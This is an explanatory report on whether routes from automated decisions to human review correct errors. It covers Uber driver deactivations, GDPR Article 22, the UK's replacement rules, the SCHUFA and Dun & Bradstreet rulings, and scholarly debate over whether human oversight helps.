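# Do routes from automated decisions to human review work?

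## Routes from an automated decision to a human, and how to measure whether they work

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely shapes, using data about them, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, whether a bank offers a loan, or whether a driver may keep working through an app. Because software gets some of these decisions wrong, legislatures, companies and public agencies often promise a route to a human, meaning any arrangement that lets a person have a human look at an automated decision that affects them. These routes differ in who starts the review, when the human gets involved and what the human may change. It is harder to establish how often they correct wrong decisions than to count successful appeals.

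Early in 2026 Uber deactivated the account of Aiesha Knowles, a single mother who drove for the company in the Chicago area, for "fake documentation". The document was a temporary driving licence she had downloaded from the Secretary of State's website. She telephoned Uber about eight times, according to *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026), a report for the television station ABC7 Chicago (one of the reporters shares the driver's surname). The first three representatives told her that an AI system had flagged the licence and that they would pass it to someone to look at. She could not show it in person, and Uber rejected her electronic appeal. Days after the station contacted the company, Uber reopened the account, apologised, and paid her estimated earnings for the three months she had lost.

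Uber said that a human reviewer, not AI, had wrongly judged the licence to be fraudulent, which does not match what its representatives had told her. If that is right, a human had already looked at the case without preventing the error, so the presence of a human in the process is a poor test of whether a route works.

### Three routes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, gives people legal rights over "solely automated" decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, meaning that nobody with the authority, information and time to change the outcome has actually considered the case. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI and Shoosmiths' guide to the British version of the law, sets out people's rights to obtain human intervention, express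 their views and contest the result. The UK Parliament rewrote that version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Customer service uses a different arrangement, the handover, in which an AI system transfers a live query or complaint to a human agent. The customer may ask for the transfer, the system may start it, or a supervisor may step in. Often the conversation has stalled before the system has reached a decision that the customer could contest.

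Benefits systems rely on appeals, which are requests for someone to review a decision already made, either within the organisation or outside it, such as at a tribunal. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes how agencies in the United States now use algorithms for tasks such as deciding how many hours of home care a person receives. Appeals are much older than this software, so the people who review them now have to catch a new kind of error.

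Uber's review procedure resembles the benefits appeal, but a private company runs it. In Europe, a driver in the same position might also invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, and Dutch courts have considered whether Uber drivers can do so.

### Approval before the decision and review after it

Human review can mean either first-line sign-off or an appeal. In first-line sign-off, a human approves a machine's recommendation before it takes effect, without a request from the person affected. In an appeal, that person asks for a review of a decision that has already been made. Uber's stated practice is an example of sign-off. In ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026), the company said that "detection systems" may flag a driver but that it deactivates nobody without a human review.

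The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). "Human involvement" is the part people play while the organisation is making the decision, and "human intervention" is the review that a person can request afterwards. Spot checks by staff do not satisfy the duty to provide intervention, because the person affected by the decision does not start them. If human sign-off is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the special right to human intervention does not apply. A company that has staff sign off on every decision may therefore owe its users less review afterwards, at least under this part of the law.

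The two kinds of review also give the reviewer different information. Someone who signs off a recommendation normally sees the same information the machine used, while someone who hears an appeal can learn what the file leaves out. Among the drivers whom ABC7 Chicago helped, one had a new licence in her married name, and another had one without his middle initial, because it does not appear on his birth certificate. Both look like discrepancies on paper, but the drivers could have explained them in a minute. Sign-off can also be minimal. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe a range that starts at a simple yes or no to the machine's recommendation, and they argue that reviewers need time and support to overturn it. Whether reviewers merely follow the machine in practice, which is known as deference, is a separate empirical question.

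### Five stages and the correction share

For an appeal or a request for intervention to correct a wrong decision, five things have to happen in order.

The person must learn of the decision and understand that they can contest it. Washington State requires a rideshare company that deactivates a driver to send a written reason and notice that the driver may have a right of appeal, according to the state Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. Elsewhere a driver may get much less. One driver in the ABC7 Chicago report said Uber told her in its message only that it had deactivated her for fraud.

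The person must then ask for a review. In a policy document filed with Colorado's labour department, Uber (2026) directs drivers to a Review Center in its app, where they can submit evidence. An organiser with a drivers' union in Oregon told the Economic Hardship Reporting Project that communicating through an app is particularly hard for drivers who speak English as a second language (*Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs*, 2026).

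The request must next reach a human who can act on it. Aiesha Knowles, for example, spoke to several people, but they could only pass her case along.

The ICO's draft guidance asks for a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, has access to the data the system used, and must consider any new evidence the person affected supplies.

Finally, the person must get a remedy, such as a reopened account or payment of the benefit, and ideally compensation for any losses. Delay makes the remedy less useful. The ICO's draft allows an organisation one month to act on a request and up to two more if the request is complex, which is a long time for someone whose rent depends on the answer.

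The share of all wrong decisions that a route puts right is its correction share. It is the product of the success rates at the five stages:

**correction share = learns × asks × reaches a reviewer × wins on review × gets the remedy**

Each rate is a proportion of the people who got through the previous stage, counting only those whose decision was wrong. Without this restriction, the rates could treat correctly rejected appeals as failures of the review process.

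In an invented example, an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 60% (600) understand that they can contest the refusal, and one in five of those (120) asks for a review. Of those who ask, 80% (96) reach a reviewer, and half of the 96 win. If everyone who wins gets the full remedy, the route corrects 48 of the 1,000 refusals, a correction share of 4.8%. The table shows what happens if the agency improves only one stage.

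| Invented example | Understand | Ask | Reach a reviewer | Win | Corrected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 48 |
| Better reviewers | 60% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 86 |
| Twice as many ask | 60% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 96 |

Raising the reviewers' success rate from 50% to 90% would be a large and probably expensive improvement, but it would correct fewer refusals than doubling the share of people who ask for a review. Even reviewers who never made a mistake would correct only 96 refusals, because the other 904 people never reach them. In general, the stage with the lowest rate has the most room to improve. If everyone who understood the refusal asked for a review, the agency would correct 240.

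The multiplication holds exactly for any given group of people, but an agency may not be able to change one rate without changing the others. More requests may mean longer queues or less time for each case. People who request a review only after encouragement may have errors that are harder to prove. A campaign to encourage appeals will also bring in many people whose refusals were correct, and reviewing their cases takes time without increasing the correction share.

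Corrections that come from outside the review route are not evidence that it works. Aiesha Knowles got her account back with a television station's help after the route had failed her. Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire, lost his account in 2021 after facial recognition checks. He won a settlement, helped by funding from a trade union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, according to the Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Few people in his position will find such backing.

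### Why many successful appeals can mean few corrected errors

Organisations more often have figures for two simpler measures. The use rate is the share of people with an adverse decision who ask for human review. The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes in the person's favour. A high reversal rate is good news for those who appealed, but it leaves out everyone who dropped out before review.

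In the second row of the table, if nobody else appeals, the reversal rate is 90% and the correction share is under 9%. The two can also move independently. At the starting point, 48 of 96 reviews succeed. If another 96 people appeal correct refusals and lose, the reversal rate falls from 50% to 25% and the correction share does not change.

In practice, it is hard to measure what share of wrong decisions human review corrects, because nobody has a list of them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on how online platforms remove content, shows how much this matters. If a platform makes a million removals and 99% of them are right, about 10,000 are wrongful; if 98% are right, about 20,000 are. If the platform reversed 5,000 wrongful removals on appeal, it would have corrected half its errors in the first case and a quarter in the second, and nobody could tell which from the appeal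 figures alone.

Chicago's data on drivers have the same gap. The Economic Hardship Reporting Project found that about 3.5% of the more than 30,000 drivers deactivated by rideshare platforms between January 2019 and July 2026 regained access. The reversal rate is unknown because the figure does not separate drivers who appealed from those who did not. The correction share is also unknown, since many of the deactivations were presumably justified, but the figure sets an upper limit on it for any assumed error rate. If 5% of deactivations were wrong, the platforms corrected at most 70% of their errors; if 20% were wrong, they corrected at most 17.5%. There is little evidence for choosing between these error rates. Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed platform workers in Texas and found 40 who had lost access to a platform, nearly half of whom were later cleared of wrongdoing. That hints at a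 high error rate, but a sample of 40 people in another state cannot establish the rate for Chicago.

### How common such decisions are, and what the public thinks of them

According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large firms. Use is much higher in finance, where three quarters of UK firms used AI in 2024 and 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, though only 2% of these automated uses were fully autonomous. In the public sector, a central register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools by November 2025, though not all of them make decisions by themselves. They include tools to detect welfare fraud and to score the risk of claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age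 benefit.

The 1% figure depends heavily on how firms describe their systems. Since a decision with meaningful human involvement is not automated in the legal sense, many organisations call their software "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that true prevalence is low because humans remain involved, but its own research on recruitment gives some reason to doubt this. According to the law firm Keystone Law (2026), the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. A sample of 30 employers in one field cannot provide a national estimate. However, an employer that does not know it is taking automated decisions is unlikely to tell applicants that they can ask for human review, so those applicants do not get past the first stage of the route.

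The impact assessment wrongly states that 91% of UK adults are concerned that computers will make important decisions without human input. The survey it cites, the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, gives that figure only for a small sample of "digitally disengaged" adults, who make very little use of digital services and whom researchers interviewed by telephone in 2024. This group was more worried than the online population about every risk listed, often by a wide margin.

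NatCen, a British social research organisation, provides better evidence. It found that concern about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25, and that 65% of adults said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human. People may want appeals for reasons beyond correcting errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which job seekers chose between hypothetical hiring systems. They valued a right of appeal about as much when the system made errors in 10% of cases as when it made them in 30%. If they wanted appeals only to fix mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were more common. The experiment did not test an error-free system, so it cannot show how much people would value a right of appeal when there were no errors to correct.

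## Three views on whether human review protects people

Having a human hear an appeal may not protect a person any better, even if that person wants it. Some lawyers and researchers who have studied these routes see human review as a right that regulators and courts should enforce. Others think it gives false assurance, because reviewers miss the machine's errors and their presence makes a bad system look safe. A third group would rather improve the automated decisions, which they expect to protect more people than reviewing cases one at a time.

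Catherine Taylor's case is a useful test for all three views. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, did not get the federal housing assistance she sought because an automated background check that gathered data from the web had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when what the data scientist Cathy O'Neil called "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes the case seriously but concludes that it does not justify a general right to human review.

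### Human review as a right worth enforcing

Software decides from the facts in its records, using rules or statistical patterns its developers set beforehand. Those records may omit a fact that matters to only a few people, or contain errors. Huq, who opposes the right, acknowledges that training data can have similar gaps and that otherwise accurate databases can contain false entries.

The person affected often knows a fact that the organisation is missing. Taylor presumably knew what the background check had got wrong, and the Chicago driver with a new married name could explain why her licence did not match. The organisation may never learn such facts if nobody with authority listens.

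Supporters add that someone must be answerable for a decision even if the machine makes no mistakes. They argue that an organisation that takes something from a person owes that person reasons and a hearing before someone responsible for the result. Research on procedural justice, associated with Tom Tyler, found that people comply more readily with officials who listen to them, although other researchers have since challenged that evidence. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) links the same idea to AI and defines contestability as a process in which people can challenge a decision and obtain a revised one, which a sympathetic listener with no power to change the outcome could not provide.

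Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose that the United States give individuals a right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the constitutional principle that government must treat people by fair procedures. They observe that American proposals relied mostly on rules for whole systems, such as audits before launch, and they want the individual right in addition to those rules. They also sort ways of contesting a decision along two axes, one from precise rules to open standards and the other from guaranteed procedural steps to guaranteed substantive rights, which gives four basic designs. Their examples include the GDPR and the American procedure for disputing a credit card charge. Card companies already hear disputes in large numbers, which helps answer a common worry that private companies could not do so.

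European data protection authorities have concentrated on making sure human involvement is genuine. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes the Article 29 Working Party, the authorities' former joint body, as insisting that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The UK's ICO likewise warned that a human's rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), a study of European rulings, concludes that nominal review fails the law's test if reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the machine's output or no authority to depart from it.

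Green makes the best objection, that a right to ask for human intervention leaves it to individuals to act after the decision has harmed them, and many have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so. These people drop out in the first two of the route's five stages.

Supporters have two replies. Mike defends the reading of Article 22 that the EU's highest court adopted in 2023, under which the article prohibits solely automated decisions unless the organisation can point to an exception. Mike argues that if people first had to learn of such a decision and then object, the burden would fall most heavily on those least able to do so. This answers only part of Green's objection, because an organisation that qualifies for an exception may still automate the decision, and the person must then ask for review. The other reply is to let people act together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation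 in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, under which a claimants' organisation could challenge a faulty system on behalf of people who would never have appealed. The proposal would need new law in most places.

### Human review as false assurance

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green judges that all three approaches fail, for reasons that build on one another.

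People rarely do the job that these policies give them. In most of the evidence Green gathered, they follow wrong advice from algorithms and reject good advice. Green thinks the task itself explains why. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. Requiring "meaningful" review does not solve the problem. Policies that use the word call for reviewers who may override the machine, understand how it works, and weigh everything else in the file. American judges can already override risk scores, and Green finds that they often use this power badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong, and training reduces over-reliance but does not remove it.

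Promising human review that does not work causes harm, because the promise helps weak systems win approval. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consult its scores in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since judges have no reason to consult scores that may not change any sentence, and the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some.

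The reviewer then takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers "at the expense of the nearest human operator". At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed there was too much water. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the tank they relied on instead stayed full. Managers had also allowed a recurring filter problem to continue. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that early press coverage left out the other causes, with headlines such as "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

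Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In its account of Aiesha Knowles's case, Uber also blames the nearest person, the reviewer. Uber may be right, but on Elish's view its account would still be incomplete, because somebody at the company decided what the reviewer saw and how long the reviewer had.

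Recent work puts this view more strongly. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the purposes proposed for the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl wants the law to support human agency by other means as well as, or instead of, humans in the loop. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check each draft and sign it if they agree. A referee who disagrees must revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy, so signing is the easier choice, especially for a tired referee.

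Most of this evidence concerns first-line sign-off rather than appeals, which is an obvious difficulty for Green. Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, and in most of the studies Green cites, a professional or a volunteer sees a score. An appeal is different because the affected person can bring new facts. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly complains that this research usually centres on the professional who uses the system and less often examines whether the person subject to the decision can question it.

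Green replies briefly on appeals, arguing that they come late, that few people use them, and that reviewers are no better than anyone else at judging an algorithm's output. The first two points are strong. The third is weaker, since a reviewer with a corrected document may not need to judge the algorithm at all. Taylor's helper, for example, only had to find out that the record was wrong.

Green's conclusion is less drastic than the criticism suggests. Green argues that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they adopt a system, rather than simply remove the humans. The default assumption should be that oversight does not work. The proposal has two stages.

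In the first, the agency writes a justification. It must rule out uses that would violate basic rights, however accurate the algorithm is, and consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. Humans should decide alone if the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has performed well, the algorithm can play the main role, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the agency wants humans and software to work together, it must test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use it. It may go ahead only if decisions improve and people can check the algorithm as expected. It must also plan to monitor the officials' use of the algorithm afterwards, for instance by tracking overrides for racial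 disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification, and the public or an elected body decides. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This would have stopped some bad systems, but it does little for a person whom an approved system gets wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore combine the two positions for public benefits. They say an agency should first ask whether to use an algorithm at all and, if it does use one, should involve humans in individual decisions and give them the power to change the outcome. They state that human oversight doesn't solve everything but does improve outcomes. However, they cite Green's article for this, which comes close to the opposite conclusion, so their claim needs other evidence.

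### Better automated decisions for everyone

Huq shares Green's low opinion of human overrides but, unlike Green, argues that a person affected by a faulty machine decision should get a better machine decision. The argument covers decisions that agencies make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as those about welfare eligibility or bail. It excludes questions of ethics and of cause and effect, which the software of 2020 could not settle.

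Huq argues that, within those limits, machines often make fewer errors than people, and that people are inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This gives the argument some support but does not prove it. When two judges would sentence the same case differently, at least one must be departing from the ideal sentence, but consistent sentences can also be wrong, and Huq concedes that disparity alone does not prove a system flawed.

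Review also takes scarce time, which may go to the wrong people. Huq expects wealth, social class and access to information to predict who appeals. Some people will appeal to correct a real error, but others will hope to persuade a human to overturn a correct refusal. Reviewers cannot always tell these cases apart, so they will correct some errors and create new ones.

A small invented example shows when that matters. An agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 100 appeal, and so do 90 of the 900 whom it refused correctly. If reviewers judge 80% of both kinds of appeal correctly, they put right 24 wrong refusals and wrongly reverse 18 correct ones, and the total number of errors falls by six. If they judge only 70% correctly, they put right 21 and create 27, and the total rises by six. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

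**reviewers' accuracy > appeals against correct refusals ÷ all appeals**

In the example, the threshold is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%, if the two kinds of error are equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, review is worthwhile once reviewers are right more than half the time. Huq rightly warns against ignoring the cost of wrongful payments, because the money could have gone to someone in need. But that doesn't make the two errors equally bad, and a family without housing would probably disagree that they are.

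Huq's last premise is that a fault in a system should be repaired for everyone. If the training data leave out a relevant fact, the agency should add it. Correcting one case at a time, which Huq calls a "retail" response, keeps the faulty system in use and may delay the repair. So the question about Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, and an error in her case alone is not enough to show that it was.

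Huq tentatively suggests replacing a right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Huq uses "well-calibrated" to cover sound training data, ordinary industry standards of performance, and respect for due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, which is that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Huq also doubts that human review is always the more dignified option. A welfare claimant may prefer an impersonal system to a powerful stranger who exposes and judges their failings.

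The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. According to NatCen's figures, British opinion has so far moved in the opposite direction.

Campaigners for looser rules favour a similar policy for different reasons. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, writes from the position of the International Center for Law & Economics, which wants lighter European data rules. He welcomes a European Commission proposal that would have made it clearer when a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract, even if a human could have made that decision. He objects that the EU's member states have kept Article 22's prohibition in principle and moved the clarification out of the binding text. His argument is about legal certainty and the power of regulators.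 He offers no evidence that more automation would mean fewer wrong decisions, so he adds little to Huq's case beyond political support.

The best objection to Huq is that someone has to find the faults before anyone can fix them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can expose errors throughout a system and save the government money in the long run. Huq accepts that individual review may help find such problems, but regards audits and direct tests of the software as better tools. How far those tools can replace appeals depends on the kind of error. An audit should find a rule that miscalculates thousands of payments, but it is less likely to find that one applicant's record contains someone else's conviction, because that record looks like any other.

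Huq also argues that an appellant's new facts or reasons will rarely make a difference where the law fixes exactly which facts count. This argument fails for the same reason, since even the strictest rule produces the wrong result when one of the listed facts is false.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, instead criticise the common assumption that human judgement is so poor that adding or substituting a machine must improve it. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq would also exclude many such decisions from automation, so the disagreement is over which ones to exclude. Whether a claimant earned less than a set amount last month is a question of fact, but it is harder to classify whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment.

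### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreement is partly about values, such as whether people deserve a hearing that is unlikely to change anything. But much of it is about facts, and the three positions lead to different expectations on four factual questions. Few people who hold these positions make explicit forecasts, so the table shows what their premises imply. Inference was especially necessary for the last question, because Green and Huq wrote before companies used conversational AI agents to handle customers' cases.

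| Question | Review is a right worth enforcing | Review gives false assurance | Better decisions protect more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do authorities enforce the law? | Firm enforcement leads to real review and better outcomes | Organisations add a nominal human and escape the rules | Enforcement helps individuals and leaves the faulty system running |
| Do people use the route and win? | Use rises with clear notice and help, and many people win with new facts | Few people ask, and those with the least means ask least | Better-off people appeal most, and reviewers also reverse correct decisions |
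| Do reviewers defer to the machine? | Deference falls when reviewers have authority, information and time | Deference survives training, and many overrides are mistaken | With a good system, following the machine usually beats overriding it |
| Can AI agents tell when to hand over a case? | Only in part, so the person must be able to demand a human | They miss unusual cases, and the human who takes over gets the blame | A well-tested system can pick out the cases that repay a human's time |

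Some findings would fit more than one view. Weak enforcement would not refute the case for a right to human review, because supporters can answer that nobody has tried it properly. Their case would be harder to defend if regulators enforced the law firmly and the people affected still fared no better. Widespread token review would support Green's view, but supporters of the right could also cite it as a reason for stricter regulators.

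A high reversal rate is similarly ambiguous by itself. It supports the argument from missing information if appellants win because they supply facts that the system lacked, but it supports Huq's worry about who benefits if wealthier or better-educated people win more often than others with equally good cases.

The disagreement about deference is more direct, and experiments can address it. Supporters of the right expect reviewers to do better with proper working conditions. Green doubts that this will be enough but calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. Green also names some promising remedies, such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's output.

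The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, sides with the sceptics on handover. Its report, as summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, lists among mistaken assumptions the belief that automated systems will transfer control to a human when a situation is atypical. Huq considers having the software ration review by allowing appeals only from people whose scores just exceed the cut-off for an adverse decision, but doubts that even this would reduce errors overall. Nor would it help someone in Taylor's position if the false entry in her record had pushed her score well past the cut-off.

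## What Article 22 and its UK replacement promise

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. Software alone rejecting a job application or an online credit application can have a similarly significant effect, according to an analysis by Covington lawyers in Privacy Laws & Business (2025). The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody objects.

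### Three exceptions and three safeguards

An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Covington lawyers point out that Article 22 has no exception for "legitimate interests", which companies use to justify much of their other data processing. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest.

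The contract exception depends on the word "necessary". A bank could almost always pay someone to review a loan application, so on a strict reading automation is cheaper but not necessary. On a looser reading it is necessary, because customers who apply online expect an answer within minutes and only software can respond to thousands of them that quickly. Explicit consent raises a different problem, because an applicant who must agree to get the loan has little real choice.

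An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The intervention comes from the "controller", the organisation responsible for the data, so the reviewer usually works for the body that made the decision. Article 22 sets no standard for the reviewer to apply. It also does not suspend the decision during the review, so a driver who contests a deactivation may stay locked out until the review ends.

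If the organisation relies on a law instead, the safeguards come from that law. The GDPR's preamble calls for human intervention in these cases too, but a preamble only guides interpretation. Benefits agencies generally act under statute, so a claimant refused by software may have a weaker guarantee under Article 22 than a loan applicant, and depends more on the ordinary appeal system.

### How a token human can remove the right

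Suppose several banks refuse someone's application. One bank leaves the decision to software and relies on the contract exception, so the applicant can demand a human. Another has trained staff who consider every application properly, so the applicant has no such right. A third pays a clerk to click "confirm". The applicant has the same right there as at the fully automated bank, because a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement, but the bank will tell the applicant that a member of staff made the decision.

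The applicant gets much the same letter from the bank with careful staff as from the bank with the clerk, and cannot see how long anyone spent on the file. By using the clerk, the bank can therefore deny in practice a right that the applicant still has in law. It may also withhold an explanation of how its system works, because the GDPR guarantees one only for decisions that fall under Article 22. To get the review or the explanation, the applicant must first show that the clerk did nothing useful, but the bank holds the evidence of what the clerk did.

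Even honest compliance has a drawback, because the careful bank's employee saw only what was in the file. The applicant can still ask to see the data and have errors corrected, but these separate rights do not oblige the bank to reconsider the loan.

### When a credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice closed one version of this loophole in its *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores of how likely people are to repay their debts. A man who was refused a loan because of a poor score asked SCHUFA to give him access to his data and correct information he considered wrong.

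The dispute was about who had made the decision. SCHUFA could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the lender could argue that its own staff had refused the loan. If both were right, nobody had taken a solely automated decision, and the lender's staff could hardly explain a score that another company had calculated. The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision covered by Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

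Article 22 can therefore now apply even when a clerk at the lender handles the case, if the clerk simply follows the score. But SCHUFA's duties now depend on how lenders use its scores. The same score is a decision when one lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, and perhaps not when another treats it as one consideration among several. The Court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". The ruling may also send people to the wrong company, since a reviewer at SCHUFA can correct a score but cannot grant a loan.

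The Court considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then withheld part of its explanation as a trade secret. The Court held that the person must receive a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and must be able to understand which data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. If the company claims trade secrecy, it may have to show the protected information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

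People often need an explanation like this to challenge a decision. Someone who learns that the assessment included another person's debt has a specific error to correct. However, the Covington lawyers note that the Court did not say in detail how companies should describe the procedure and principles, so companies can still be vague. Few people will also take a trade secrets dispute to a regulator over a phone contract.

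### Three hard cases for "solely automated"

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, sets out detailed criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person and advises organisations to record how the human took part.

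A clerk who approves every score is not meaningfully involved if they have no authority or never look at the file. Unbroken approval does not prove this, because a careful clerk would also agree with a good system most of the time. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and a careful clerk would spot half of its errors. The clerk should then reject about one score in 40. A run of 100 approvals would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, but a run of 1,000 would be practically impossible. A regulator using this test would need long records and some idea of the system's error rate.

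The ICO's example of meaningful involvement requires fairly little of the reviewer. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager may have looked only at what the system recorded. Because this review counts as meaningful involvement, an employee whose clock was faulty would have no right under these provisions to explain.

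Suppose software approves benefit claims automatically but sends every proposed refusal to an official. If the official considers each refusal properly, the refusals fall outside Article 22. The approvals fall inside it, because the wording covers any legal effect, good or bad. (The parallel UK rules for law enforcement count only adverse effects.) Only the people whose claims were approved can then demand human review under Article 22. Some of them may need it, since an agency can approve a claim for too little money, but it is hard to believe that anyone intended this result.

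If the official looks at a refusal only after the claimant complains, however, the refusal was solely automated when it took effect. The ICO reaches the same conclusion about a bank that sets credit limits by profiling and has staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome.

If a bank's software freezes an account on suspicion of fraud and an employee reviews the case two days later, the ICO's criteria suggest that the review comes too late, because a human has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision. The bank might argue that the freeze is provisional and that the employee takes the real decision. But the ICO also says that a freeze can itself be significant, since it affects the person's finances and may cause trouble elsewhere. Neither the EU nor the UK text sets a minimum duration, and the effect depends largely on the person. A ten-minute block is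 presumably trivial, but a week without money when the rent is due is not. The ICO tells organisations that cannot reliably identify who will be significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone. Even then, a week-long freeze would end well before the month allowed for a response.

Some blocks may not count as automated decisions. The ICO excludes software that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, so a card that locks after three wrong PINs would probably be excluded too. The boundary is uncertain. The analysis in Privacy Laws & Business treats a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as automated decision-making, although the rule behind it is also simple. Even a simple rule produces a wrong fine if the camera misreads the number plate.

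### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which UK organisations have had to follow since 5 February 2026. Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into law. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, so organisations look to the ICO's criteria. The ICO last revised these on 31 March 2026, and they were still a draft in June.

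The largest change is that the general prohibition has gone. A company that uses only ordinary personal data no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or consent to automate a significant decision. It can usually rely on its legitimate interests, but not on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which an organisation need not weigh the effect on the people concerned.

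| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| When an organisation may automate, using ordinary data | Only under a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent | On most lawful grounds |
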